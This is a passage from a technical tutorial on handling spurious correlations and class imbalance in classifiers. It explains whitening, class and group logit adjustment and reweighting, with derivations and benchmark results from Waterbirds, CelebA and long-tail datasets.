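Even if the final features separate core from spurious information, the retrained last layer may still rely more on the spurious information. Holstege and colleagues attribute this to the penalty on large weights. They analyze logistic regression with an L2 penalty, $\tau \lVert w \rVert_2^2$, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

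To see the preference, subtract the mean from every feature and describe the data by their principal directions $u_k$. These are perpendicular vectors of length one, the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data along $u_k$. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives $z_k = (u_k \cdot x)/\sqrt{\lambda_k}$, which has variance 1. Leaving out directions in which the data do not vary, the logit without its constant is

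$$w \cdot x = \sum_k (w \cdot u_k)(u_k \cdot x) = \sum_k v_k z_k, \qquad v_k = \sqrt{\lambda_k}\,(w \cdot u_k).$$

The coefficient $v_k$ measures how much direction $k$ typically moves the logit. Since the directions are perpendicular, the squared length of $w$ is the sum of its squared components:

$$\lVert w \rVert_2^2 = \sum_k (w \cdot u_k)^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

A direction with high variance can therefore influence the logit with a small weight. If the data have a variance of 25 along a background direction and 1 along a bird direction, the background direction needs only 1/25 of the squared weight to have the same influence. The max-margin classifier also favours high-variance directions, because it minimises $\lVert w \rVert_2^2$ among all classifiers that keep every margin at 1 or more.

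Whitening removes the preference by fitting the layer to $z$ instead of $x$. The penalty becomes $\sum_k v_k^2$, which weights every direction equally. Standardising each feature separately is not enough because it does not remove the correlations between features. If 100 standardised features always rise and fall together, each has a variance of 1, but their common direction has a variance of 100.

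The new penalty also has a simple meaning in terms of margins. For centred data and labels of $\pm 1$,

$$\sum_k v_k^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot x_i)^2 ,$$

and $(w \cdot x_i)^2$ is the squared margin of example $i$. The whitened fit thus avoids margins larger than it needs, including the extra confidence that a spurious weight brings on examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label.

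Holstege and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data. The core coordinate is close to $\pm 1$, the spurious one is close to $\pm 5$ and agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the rest are noise. Without whitening, the last layer relied heavily on the spurious coordinate and, given enough noise coordinates, used them to fit the examples where the spurious coordinate disagrees with the label. For whitened data, their theorem gives the limits of the weights when there are many examples and even more noise coordinates. With these settings, the core coordinate contributes about 0.97 to the size of the logit and the spurious one about 0.02.

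On real data, they first tested a linear probe, a linear layer fitted to frozen features. They fitted it to the training set with balanced classes and used no group labels, not even to choose the penalty. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over raw features and by 23.6 over standardised ones. It also improved accuracy significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI.

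They then checked whether the weights had moved away from high-variance directions, using the Rayleigh quotient

$$\mathrm{rq}(w) = \frac{w^{\top} \hat\Sigma\, w}{w^{\top} w},$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. This is the variance of the data along the direction of $w$. Whitening lowered it on all three datasets, including MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy hardly changed. High variance is therefore not a reliable sign that a feature is spurious. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in this sense and may even be needed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The frozen features in Freeze then Train point the same way, since they are the directions of greatest variance in a pretrained network and they helped to preserve the core feature.

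DFR has less to gain from whitening because the spurious feature is much less useful for predicting the label in balanced data. Its weights had a low Rayleigh quotient on CelebA and MultiNLI even before whitening, which may explain why whitening did not help it significantly there. Whitening did improve DFR on Waterbirds, but under unusual conditions. The version used by Holstege and colleagues has the spurious correlation in its validation set too, with only 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced subset had 52 images, compared with about 500 in the usual version. They also used an L2 penalty instead of DFR's original L1 penalty, and the derivation above does not apply directly to the L1 penalty.

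Whitening can fail when the number of examples is close to the number of features. Some directions then have almost no variance in the sample, and dividing by their standard deviation turns them into large, uninformative coordinates. Plain whitening did badly in this case on the artificial data. Holstege and colleagues reduced the problem with a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts the measured variances before the division. The estimator made no significant difference on the three real datasets.

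### Where refitting remains strong

Defenders of last-layer retraining accept that the features can be improved. Kirichenko and colleagues say the last layer is the main problem only when the spurious correlation is imperfect or the core feature is not much harder to learn than the spurious one.

Their ImageNet-9 baseline supports this view. Without being refit on altered images, it classified 92% of objects correctly on a black background and 86% on random backgrounds. Most of the information about the objects was therefore available, and misleading backgrounds caused part of the error.

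DFR also works well in the critics' own experiments when the core feature is reliable. When Ye and colleagues flipped no labels, refitting the last layer on ordinary ERM features scored 95.0% on Waterbirds, slightly more than their remedy. Their condition that core noise be lower than spurious noise is also easy to meet on the original CelebA data, where they put the spurious noise at 42%. The failures they found occurred when they deliberately weakened the link between the core feature and the label, a case the standard benchmarks do not cover.

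Chew and Wang trained their networks from random weights, so pretraining on ImageNet cannot explain their results. DFR still beat ERM on all six datasets, by 5.4 to 23.4 points, and it beat Group DRO on CelebA and UrbanCars, a set of car images with more than one spurious feature. When they trained the feature extractor with a loss designed to produce better features, both DFR and their own method improved, so better features and a better last layer can be combined.

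This defence holds better for accuracy than for independence from the spurious feature. On Dominoes, DFR raised accuracy from 67.5% to 75.6%, but swapping the digit still changed its output much more than it changed the output of a network trained without the correlation. Testing on balanced groups can show that a classifier works on the combinations in the test set. A swap or removal test is also needed if the spurious feature might later take a form missing from those groups, such as a new kind of patch on a skin image.

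## What does shifting the logits do, and can it remove reliance on a spurious feature?

Logit adjustment only adds a constant to each logit, so it changes even less of a classifier than last-layer retraining does. Constants based on class frequencies help rare classes but cannot reduce the weight on a spurious feature. Basing them on group frequencies instead can cancel that weight, but this requires reliable information about the spurious attribute.

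### Correcting for class frequencies

Cross-entropy training fits a network's probabilities to $P(y \mid x)$, the probability that an input $x$ has the label $y$ in the training data. Bayes' rule splits this into parts:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)} .$$

The factor $P(x \mid y)$ describes what members of class $y$ look like, and the class prior $P(y)$ is the frequency of the class. $P(x)$ is the same for all classes, so it does not affect which class is most probable given the image. When an image fits two classes equally well, the more common class is more probable because its prior is larger.

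Suppose instead that all $K$ classes should count equally, whatever their size. The goal is then the highest plain average of the class accuracies. For a classifier that predicts $\hat y(x)$, this average is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_y P\bigl(\hat y(x) = y \mid y\bigr) = \frac{1}{K}\int P\bigl(x \mid \hat y(x)\bigr)\,dx .$$

The best choice at each $x$ is therefore the class with the largest $P(x \mid y)$, which is proportional to $P(y \mid x)/P(y)$. Since the logit $f_y(x)$ estimates $\log P(y \mid x)$ up to a constant shared by all classes, the best classifier subtracts $\log P(y)$ from each logit and picks the class with the largest result.

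With two classes, shifting the logits is the same as correcting the decision threshold, an older technique. Waterbirds make up 23.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so the adjusted classifier predicts "waterbird" whenever the original probability of that class exceeds 23.2% instead of 50%.

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, developed two versions for neural networks. The post-hoc version leaves training unchanged and predicts

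$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_k \bigl[f_k(x) - \tau \log \pi_k\bigr],$$

where $\pi_k$ is the frequency of class $k$ in the training data and $\tau$ sets the strength of the shift. Bayes' rule gives $\tau = 1$, but it assumes that the network's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often its predictions come true. If an overconfident network's logits are all twice as large as they should be, the correct rule is to maximise $f_k/2 - \log \pi_k$. This gives the same predictions as $\tau = 2$.

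The other version puts the shift inside the training loss:

$$\ell(x, y) = -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x) + \tau \log \pi_y}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x) + \tau \log \pi_k}} .$$

Here the shift has the opposite sign. During training, it raises the logits of common classes relative to those of rare ones, so the network has to produce higher logits for rare classes to fit their labels. At test time, the classifier drops the shift and picks the class with the largest $f_k(x)$.

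The adjusted loss and the post-hoc rule are related by a change of variables. If $g_k = f_k + \tau \log \pi_k$, the adjusted loss is the ordinary cross-entropy of $g$, and predicting with $f_k = g_k - \tau \log \pi_k$ is the post-hoc rule. Menon and colleagues therefore expect no difference between the two when the training objective is convex, as it is for a linear layer on frozen features. When the whole network is trained, the two may reach different solutions. Menon and colleagues also warn against combining them, which would apply the correction twice. On Waterbirds, that would raise the waterbird logit relative to the landbird logit by 2.4 instead of 1.2.

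They tested both versions on four datasets with many rare classes. CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT are collections of small images, altered so that the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest. iNaturalist contains photographs of 8142 species.

| Error averaged over classes | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.2% | 61.6% | 53.1% | 38.7% |
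| Weight vectors rescaled, best strength | 21.5% | 58.8% | 49.4% | 34.1% |
| Post-hoc shift, $\tau = 1$ | 22.6% | 58.2% | 49.7% | 34.0% |
| Post-hoc shift, best $\tau$ | 19.1% | 57.9% | 49.6% | 33.8% |
| Shift inside the loss, $\tau = 1$ | 22.3% | 56.1% | 48.9% | 33.6% |

At $\tau = 1$, the shift inside the loss was better than the post-hoc shift on all four datasets, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. Tuning $\tau$ made a large difference only on CIFAR-10-LT.

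The second row is the weight rescaling of Kang and colleagues. It did about as well as the post-hoc shift on ImageNet-LT, but Menon and colleagues point out two weaknesses. With Adam, a common training algorithm, rare classes no longer had shorter weight vectors, so the lengths could not be used to identify which classes needed help. Rescaling also cannot change the sign of a logit, so a rare class with a logit of −0.5 can never overtake a common class with a logit of 1. It can if we subtract more than 1.5 from the common class's logit.

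### When class frequencies are the wrong correction

The derivation assumes that the logits are accurate estimates of $\log P(y \mid x)$. If they are not, the prior that the network has absorbed may differ from the class frequencies. Bhat, More and colleagues (2024), in *Prior2Posterior*, estimate the absorbed prior by averaging the network's predicted probabilities over the $n$ training images:

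$$\hat\pi_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k \mid x_i) .$$

They then subtract the log of the estimated prior, $\log \hat\pi_k$, instead of the log of the class frequency, $\log \pi_k$. On a version of CIFAR-100-LT where the most common class has 200 times as many examples as the rarest, accuracy was 43.4% with ERM, 48.7% after shifting by class frequencies and 49.6% after shifting by the estimated prior. Across six versions of the CIFAR datasets, accuracy was 0.1 to 1.1 points higher with the estimated prior than with class frequencies.

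The same method can correct bias that remains after training with the logit-adjusted loss. It removes only the bias still present in the predictions, so it is consistent with the warning against combining the two versions. The gain reached 5.0 points on CIFAR-10-LT with a 200-fold imbalance but was at most 0.3 points on CIFAR-100-LT.

More recently, *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (Zhu, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found the same mismatch by comparing average predicted probabilities with class frequencies after ordinary training. For the rarest classes, the average probability was 12.9% below the true frequency on ImageNet-LT and 71.6% below it on CIFAR-100-LT. For the most common classes, it was slightly too high. Such networks favour common classes by more than the class counts suggest, so a stronger shift may work better.

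*Generalised Balanced Softmax* therefore varied the strength of the shift inside the loss, and on most of its datasets a strength other than 1 worked best. On Places-LT, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene, accuracy averaged over classes was 29.6% at a strength of 1.1, 30.7% at 1.3 and 30.2% at 1.6. Raising the strength from 1.1 to 1.6 increased accuracy on the rarest classes from 20.4% to 29.4% but reduced it on the most common ones from 35.5% to 31.2%. The paper appears to choose the strength by accuracy on the test images, which makes the gain from tuning look larger than it would be in practice.

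When a last layer is trained to the minimum of ordinary cross-entropy, its average predicted probability for each class $k$ on the training data equals that class's frequency. This is because the derivative of the average loss with respect to the intercept $b_k$ is the average predicted probability minus the frequency, and this derivative is zero at the minimum. The two can still differ on new images, or on the training data if a penalty also applies to the intercepts or training stops early.

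If a class does not look the same in training and in use, the correct shift contains an extra term,

$$\log \zeta_y(x) = \log \frac{P_{\text{train}}(x \mid y)}{P_{\text{test}}(x \mid y)},$$

which logit adjustment treats as zero. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* shows that training itself can create such a difference. When its authors fine-tuned all of CLIP on data with rare classes, the features of those classes came out differently for training images than for test images. Even with the logit-adjusted loss, overall accuracy was lower than when they trained only a classifier on frozen features: 72.9% against 73.5% on ImageNet-LT, and 46.4% against 48.5% on Places-LT.

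With a spurious feature, the extra term comes from the data. If only the mix of backgrounds changes between the Waterbirds training and test sets, this term is $\log(0.05/0.5) = -2.3$ for a waterbird on land and $\log(0.95/0.5) = 0.64$ for a waterbird on water, so no single constant for the class "waterbird" can equal both.

### A class shift moves only the intercept

For two classes, the prediction depends only on the log-odds, which is the difference between the two logits:

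$$f_1(x) - f_0(x) = (w_1 - w_0)\cdot\phi(x) + (b_1 - b_0).$$

A class shift adds $\tau\log(\pi_0/\pi_1)$ to the log-odds of every image. This changes the intercept $b_1 - b_0$ but not the weights $w_1 - w_0$, so the boundary between the classes moves parallel to itself. Replacing a land background with water changes the log-odds by as much as it did before the shift.

If only the last layer is trained, putting the shift inside the loss doesn't change the best weights, as long as any penalty doesn't apply to the intercepts, because the intercepts can absorb the constants exactly. If the whole network is trained, the features may change, but the loss still contains no information about the spurious attribute.

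Suppose, for example, that the label $y$ and the attribute $a$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and that they agree 95% of the time. Given $y$, the core feature $z$ is normally distributed with mean $y$ and variance 1, regardless of $a$. The classifier takes both $z$ and $a$ as input.

The two normal densities differ in logarithm by $2z$, and the attribute contributes $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ in its own direction. With unlimited data, ERM therefore learns the log-odds

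$$2z + 2.94\,a .$$

When $y = a = +1$, the prediction is correct if $z > -1.47$, which happens 99.3% of the time. When $y = +1$ and $a = -1$, it is correct only if $z > 1.47$, which happens 31.8% of the time. The results for $y = -1$ mirror these. Because the classes are equally common, the class shift is $\log(0.5/0.5) = 0$ and does not change any predictions.

No other constant would raise the worst-group accuracy either. Minority examples with $y = +1$ and $a = -1$ have average log-odds of −0.94, while those with $y = -1$ and $a = +1$ have average log-odds of +0.94. The first group should have the higher average, but adding the same constant to both groups doesn't change which is higher. A positive constant improves accuracy on the first group and lowers it on the second.

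A class shift can still raise worst-group accuracy if the worst group belongs to a rare class. If only 20% of the examples have $y = +1$ and everything else stays the same, the class shift adds $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ to the log-odds.

| Group | Share of data | ERM | After the class shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y=+1$, $a=+1$ | 19% | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| $y=+1$, $a=-1$ | 1% | 12.2% | 31.8% |
| $y=-1$, $a=-1$ | 76% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
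| $y=-1$, $a=+1$ | 4% | 58.7% | 31.8% |

The shift raises worst-group accuracy by almost 20 points but lowers accuracy on the other minority group by 27 points. Changing $a$ from $-1$ to $+1$ raises the log-odds by 5.89 both before and after the shift, so higher worst-group accuracy after a class shift is not evidence that the classifier relies less on the spurious feature.

CelebA and Waterbirds resemble this second case, since blond men and waterbirds on land each belong to the rarer class in their dataset. MultiNLI resembles the first case because its classes are equally common.

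Zhu, Cui and colleagues use a class shift to make a classifier rely more on the spurious feature. They infer the groups from a deliberately biased classifier, and they add the shift to that classifier's loss so that its mistakes reflect the spurious feature and not the class frequencies.

A shift that varies with the features can change the weights. Yavari and Moallem (2026), in *Neural Prior Estimation*, train a small linear module alongside the classifier and subtract its outputs, which tend to be higher for more common classes, from the logits. If the module computes $A\phi(x) + c$, the subtraction changes the classifier's weight matrix from $W$ to $W - A$. But the module's outputs are a proxy for class frequency, so there is no reason to expect $A$ to cancel the spurious part of $W$. Their experiments cover rare classes, not spurious features.

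### Shifting by group

To correct for the attribute as well, the goal has to change from equal weight for every class to equal weight for every group. The derivation is the same as before. Group-balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{y,a} P\bigl(\hat y(x) = y \mid y, a\bigr) = \frac{1}{|G|}\int \sum_a P\bigl(x \mid \hat y(x), a\bigr)\,dx ,$$

so the best prediction at each $x$ is the class with the largest $\sum_a P(x \mid y, a)$. Applying Bayes' rule to each group gives the group-balanced rule, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction*:

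$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_y \sum_a \frac{P(y, a \mid x)}{P(y, a)} .$$

The rule divides the probability of each group by that group's frequency and then adds up the results for each class. If $x$ reveals the attribute, as a photograph usually reveals its background, only the term for the actual attribute $a_x$ remains. Taking its logarithm gives

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_y \bigl[f_y(x) - \log P(y, a_x)\bigr].$$

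Since $\log P(y,a) = \log P(y) + \log P(a \mid y)$, this equals the class shift plus a correction for how often the attribute occurs in each class. On Waterbirds, the two shifts change the log-odds for "waterbird" as follows.

| Background | Waterbirds among training images | Class shift | Group shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 1.6% | +1.20 | +4.13 |
| Water | 85.2% | +1.20 | −1.75 |

The two shifts have opposite signs on water. Waterbirds are rare overall, so the class shift favours predicting "waterbird" on both backgrounds. The group shift raises the evidence needed to predict "waterbird" on water, because waterbirds are common there. If $a$ is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, the group shift is $1.19 - 2.94a$, which changes both the intercept and the weight on the background.

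In the balanced example, the group shift subtracts $2.94a$ from the log-odds and leaves $2z$, so the prediction depends only on the core feature.

| | ERM, $2z + 2.94a$ | After the group shift, $2z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority groups | 99.3% | 84.1% |
| Minority groups | 31.8% | 84.1% |
| Mean accuracy | 96.0% | 84.1% |
| Group-balanced accuracy | 65.6% | 84.1% |

Mean accuracy falls by almost 12 points because the attribute helps predict the label in data with this correlation. The core feature alone predicts the label correctly 84.1% of the time, and no shift can make it more informative.

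We can also apply the group shift inside the loss by adding $\log P(y, a)$ to the logits during training. In the example, $f + 2.94a$ must then match the true log-odds $2z + 2.94a$, so training leads to $f = 2z$.

### The danger of guessing the attribute

The shorter form of the rule requires that $x$ reveal $a$. Suppose instead that the classifier in the balanced example receives only $z$, which does not reveal $a$. For an input with $z = 0.55$, the log-odds are 1.10, so $y = +1$ has a probability of 75%. The log-odds contain no attribute term to remove, and predicting $+1$ is already the best choice.

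Now suppose that someone guesses the attribute and applies the group shift anyway. Because $y$ is probably $+1$ and $a$ usually agrees with $y$, the best guess is $a = +1$, with a probability of 72.5%. The shift for this guess changes the log-odds to

$$1.10 - 2.94 \approx -1.85 ,$$

and the prediction flips to $-1$, which is wrong in three cases out of four. The guess came from the evidence about $y$, so the shift penalises the classifier for information that it never got from the attribute. If the same procedure is applied to every input, accuracy falls from 84.1% to 47.0%, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

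The full rule avoids this mistake because it adds up both possibilities:

| | Term for $a=+1$ | Term for $a=-1$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y=+1$ | 0.7125 / 0.475 = 1.5 | 0.0375 / 0.025 = 1.5 | 3.0 |
| $y=-1$ | 0.0125 / 0.025 = 0.5 | 0.2375 / 0.475 = 0.5 | 1.0 |

The sums have a ratio of 3 to 1, so the log-odds remain at 1.10. Using the true attribute labels in the loss would also be safe here. Given $z$ and the recorded $a$, the log-odds of $y$ are still $2z + 2.94a$, and training leads to $f = 2z$ even though $a$ is not an input to the classifier.

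A guess usually falls between these extremes. The logit correction method of Liu and colleagues takes the guess from a second network trained to rely on the spurious feature. The method works to the extent that the second network's predictions follow that feature. If they partly follow the core feature, the shift removes some of the evidence that the classifier should keep.

Errors unrelated to the core feature appear to do less harm. Zhu, Cui and colleagues randomly reassigned training examples to groups within the same class, and worst-group accuracy stayed high as long as they reassigned fewer than 10% of the examples.

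### How well do group shifts work on real data?

Zhu, Cui and colleagues tested the group shift on a linear layer with frozen CLIP features. They trained the layer to predict the inferred groups with the shift inside the loss, then summed the weights of all groups in the same class. The worst-group accuracies below are for a CLIP ResNet-50.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
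| ERM | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% |
| Inferred groups, no shift | 54.4% | 29.4% | 86.2% |
| Inferred groups, group shift | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| True groups, group shift | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

The second and third rows differ only in the shift, which added 29.9 points on Waterbirds, 61.7 on CelebA and 4.6 on MetaShift. The quality of the inferred groups also mattered. When the biased classifier had access to all the image features, including those that identify the class, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 70.0%.

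The best strength was also close to $\tau = 1$, the value Bayes' rule predicts. As $\tau$ rose from 0 to 2, mean accuracy fell steadily, while worst-group accuracy peaked at $\tau = 1.2$ on Waterbirds, 1.0 on CelebA and 0.9 on MetaShift. Fixing $\tau$ at 1 lowered worst-group accuracy by at most 1.6 points compared with the best $\tau$.

However, the last step of this method does not follow from the group-balanced rule. The rule adds up probabilities divided by group frequencies, which means adding the exponentials of the shifted logits. The paper's proof derives this sum but then replaces it with the sum of the shifted logits themselves, which can favour a different class. For example, if one class has shifted group logits of 3 and −3 and the other has 1 and 1, the exponentials add up to 20.1 and 5.4, which favours the first class, but the logits add up to 0 and 2, which favours the second.

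Both sums give the same prediction if $P(x \mid y, a)$ is the product of a factor that depends on the class and a factor that depends on the attribute. The attribute's factor then has the same effect on every class, so it drops out of the comparison. Waterbirds may come close to this condition, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that the logits for a bird and its background nearly add up to those for the whole image. Adding the logits is also more practical because it gives a single linear layer and doesn't require estimating the attribute.

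*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) applies the group shift to whole networks. The networks are trained with the true groups and predict the label and the attribute together, so each group has its own logit. The method assumes only that the distribution of inputs within each group is the same in training and in use, $P_{\text{train}}(x \mid y, a) = P_{\text{test}}(x \mid y, a)$. This still holds if waterbirds on land become more common, but not if they are of different species from those in training.

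| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Group DRO | Group shift inside the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.8% | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| CelebA | 80.8% | 87.4% | 84.7% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 76.8% | 76.3% |
| CivilComments, four groups | 68.2% | 79.7% | 79.3% |

The group shift was close to Group DRO on three datasets and 2.6 points behind on CelebA. It raised worst-group accuracy by 7.7 points on MultiNLI, where a class shift would have almost no effect.

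Sun and colleagues put the shift in the loss because they expect a post-hoc shift to fail if the network has overfitted to the spurious feature and learned too little about the core feature. This is a risk mainly when the spurious feature is perfectly or almost perfectly correlated with the label, as in the most extreme Dominoes and ColorMNIST data. A post-hoc shift also needs calibrated probabilities. Sun and colleagues calibrate them on held-out data by rescaling the logits and adding a learned constant for each group.

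Removing the influence of the attribute is not always the most accurate choice. If the mix of groups in use is known, Bayes' rule gives

$$P_{\text{new}}(y, a \mid x) \propto P_{\text{train}}(y, a \mid x)\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y, a)}{P_{\text{train}}(y, a)} ,$$

and the group-balanced rule is the special case in which all groups are equally common. Applied to the balanced example, where $x$ reveals $a$, this gives the following mean accuracies.

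| How often $y$ and $a$ agree in use | ERM | Group-balanced shift | Shift to the actual mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.0% | 84.1% | 96.0% |
| 50% | 65.6% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 35.2% | 84.1% | 96.0% |

Sun and colleagues estimate the new mix from unlabelled images. They start with the training frequencies, compute each image's group probabilities, average these over all the images to get a new estimate, and repeat until the estimate settles. They tested this on chest X-rays, using a linear layer on frozen features to detect fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the spurious attribute. As in the table, ERM got worse as the correlation moved away from its training value, the group-balanced classifier performed about equally well throughout, and the adapted classifier did best except where there was no correlation to use.

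On standard benchmarks, the adapted network had higher average accuracy than ERM on the Waterbirds test set (95.2% against 93.2%) but lower accuracy on CivilComments (85.0% against 88.0%). Sun and colleagues acknowledge that using an attribute such as sex may be unacceptable or forbidden even when it improves accuracy.

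## Are reweighting and logit adjustment the same when data is unlimited?

With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit the true probabilities, reweighting classes and shifting their logits give the same classifier. When correcting by group, reweighting always leads to the group-balanced rule, but shifting logits inside the loss does so only under extra conditions. If the model is too simple, as a linear last layer can be, the two methods can give different classifiers even when correcting by class.

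### Three routes to the same class-balanced classifier

Class weights of $1/\pi_y$ change the average loss to

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\ell(x,y)}{\pi_y}\right] = \sum_y \pi_y \cdot \frac{1}{\pi_y}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(x,y) \mid y] = \sum_y \mathbb{E}[\ell(x,y) \mid y].$$

The class frequencies cancel, so with $K$ classes the result is $K$ times the average loss on data where all classes are equally common. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) gives the same proof for any target class frequencies, weighting each class by its target frequency divided by its training frequency.

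This holds for any loss and any model. If the loss is cross-entropy and the model can assign any probabilities to each $x$, the best probabilities are proportional to the weighted frequencies of the classes at that $x$:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\pi_y}, \qquad f_y(x) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log \pi_y + c(x).$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every class, so it does not affect the prediction.

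The logit-adjusted loss fits $f_y + \log \pi_y$ to $\log P(y \mid x)$, which gives the same $f_y$ as reweighting. The post-hoc shift also gives this $f_y$ if the ERM logits equal $\log P(y \mid x)$ before the shift, which *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls the calibration assumption.

For example, suppose a Waterbirds image has a 10% probability of showing a waterbird. Landbirds are 3.3 times as common as waterbirds, so each method multiplies the 1-to-9 odds by 3.3. The probability rises to 27%, so the prediction is still "landbird".

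Weights and shifts can also share the correction. If class $y$ has weight $\alpha_y$ and the loss adds $s_y$ to its logit, the solution is

$$f_y(x) = \log P(y \mid x) + \log \alpha_y - s_y + c(x).$$

The combination is therefore correct when $s_y = \log(\alpha_y \pi_y)$, up to a constant shared by all classes. Menon and colleagues prove that every such combination has the best possible class-balanced accuracy in the limit. *Class-attribute Priors* (2024) restates their theorem with the weights as the starting point, which makes it easy to see how much shift remains to be applied:

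| Weight $\alpha_y$ | Correct shift inside the loss |
|---|---|
| $1$ | $\log \pi_y$ |
| $1/\sqrt{\pi_y}$ | $\tfrac12 \log \pi_y$ |
| $1/\pi_y$ | none |

The middle row is useful when full weights make training unstable. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the estimates more stable but biased. For class weights, the matching partial logit shift removes this bias when data is unlimited.

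### Correcting twice

Using full weights and a full shift together subtracts the log frequency twice:

$$f_y(x) = \log P(y \mid x) - 2\log \pi_y + c(x).$$

In the example above, this multiplies the odds by 3.3 a second time. The waterbird probability rises to 55%, so the prediction changes to "waterbird" even though the correct balanced probability is 27%. On Waterbirds, this classifier predicts "waterbird" whenever the original probability exceeds 8.4%, instead of 23.2%.

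Class-balanced sampling has the same effect as class weights, so combining it with the logit-adjusted loss is the same mistake. In *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020) showed from the gradients that, when the classifier is nearly always right, this combination acts like weighting class $y$ by $1/n_y^2$ instead of $1/n_y$, where $n_y$ is the number of examples in the class. They then retrained the last layer on frozen features using the logit-adjusted loss, which they call Balanced Softmax, with and without class-balanced sampling.

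| Dataset | Largest class / smallest class | Adjusted loss | Adjusted loss and balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 200 | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 100 | 83.7% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 200 | 45.1% | 42.0% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | 50.4% | 47.4% |

The double correction lowered accuracy by about three points on CIFAR-100-LT but raised it by one to two points on CIFAR-10-LT. The theory for unlimited data does not predict that gain. CIFAR-10-LT is also the only dataset where Menon and colleagues gained much from tuning the strength of the shift, so the standard correction may be the wrong size for networks trained on it. Tuning the strength directly gives more control than correcting twice.

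The same mistake is possible after last-layer retraining. The right shift depends on the class frequencies in the data used to fit the last layer, counted after any weighting or resampling. If the classes are balanced in that data, the logits need no shift, no matter how imbalanced the original training set was.

### Group weights always give the group-balanced rule

Weighting by $1/P(y,a)$ makes the group frequencies cancel in the same way. The total weight of class $y$ at a given $x$ is then the sum over its groups, so the solution is

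$$p(y \mid x) \propto \sum_a \frac{P(y, a \mid x)}{P(y, a)} .$$

This is exactly the group-balanced rule. It does not matter whether $x$ reveals the attribute, but every group must occur in the data.

The group-adjusted loss shifts the logits according to the recorded attribute of each training example, but the logits $f(x)$ themselves depend only on $x$. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

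$$\sum_a P(a \mid x)\;\mathrm{softmax}_y\bigl(f(x) + \log P(\cdot, a)\bigr) = P(y \mid x).$$

If $x$ is compatible with several values of $a$, the same $f(x)$ has to work for all of them. The solution matches the group-balanced rule in two cases.

In the first case, $x$ determines $a$, and both methods give the shorter form of the rule, $f_y(x) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y, a_x)$. For this case, Liu and colleagues prove that their loss maximises group-balanced accuracy.

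In the second, the distribution of inputs splits into a factor for the class and a factor for the attribute:

$$P(x \mid y, a) = u(x, y)\,v(x, a).$$

Bayes' rule then gives $P(y \mid x, a) \propto u(x,y)\,P(y,a)$. Setting $f_y(x) = \log u(x,y)$ therefore makes the adjusted probabilities correct for each value of $a$, so it also solves the averaged equation. Under group weights, the attribute's factor cancels when classes are compared, which again leaves $\log u(x,y)$.

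Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, state a similar condition, that $P(x \mid y,a)/P(x \mid a)$ must not depend on $a$. This is slightly stronger than necessary, because any factor that does not involve $y$ cancels. They prove only that the solution maximises a lower bound on group-balanced accuracy, which is weaker than full equivalence.

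The normalising constant can also prevent the split. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, assume that

$$P(x \mid y,a) = \frac{e^{-E_1(x,y) - E_2(x,a)}}{Z(y,a)} .$$

The numerator splits, but $Z(y,a)$, which makes the probabilities sum to one, may not. If it doesn't, the shift needs an extra $-\log Z(y,a)$ term, which the method learns as a constant for each group during training.

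### When the group-adjusted loss gives a different answer

Suppose a tightly cropped photograph hides most of the background, so $x$ no longer determines $a$. The two kinds of bird produce this crop with the following invented probabilities.

| $P(x \mid y,a)$ | On land | On water | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Landbird | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The crop is evidence for a landbird if the hidden background is land and for a waterbird if it is water, so the class and the attribute cannot be separated here. Group weights give a waterbird probability of $0.4/0.9$, or 44%, so the prediction is "landbird". With the group frequencies of the Waterbirds training set, solving the equation for the group-adjusted loss gives 56%, which changes the prediction to "waterbird".

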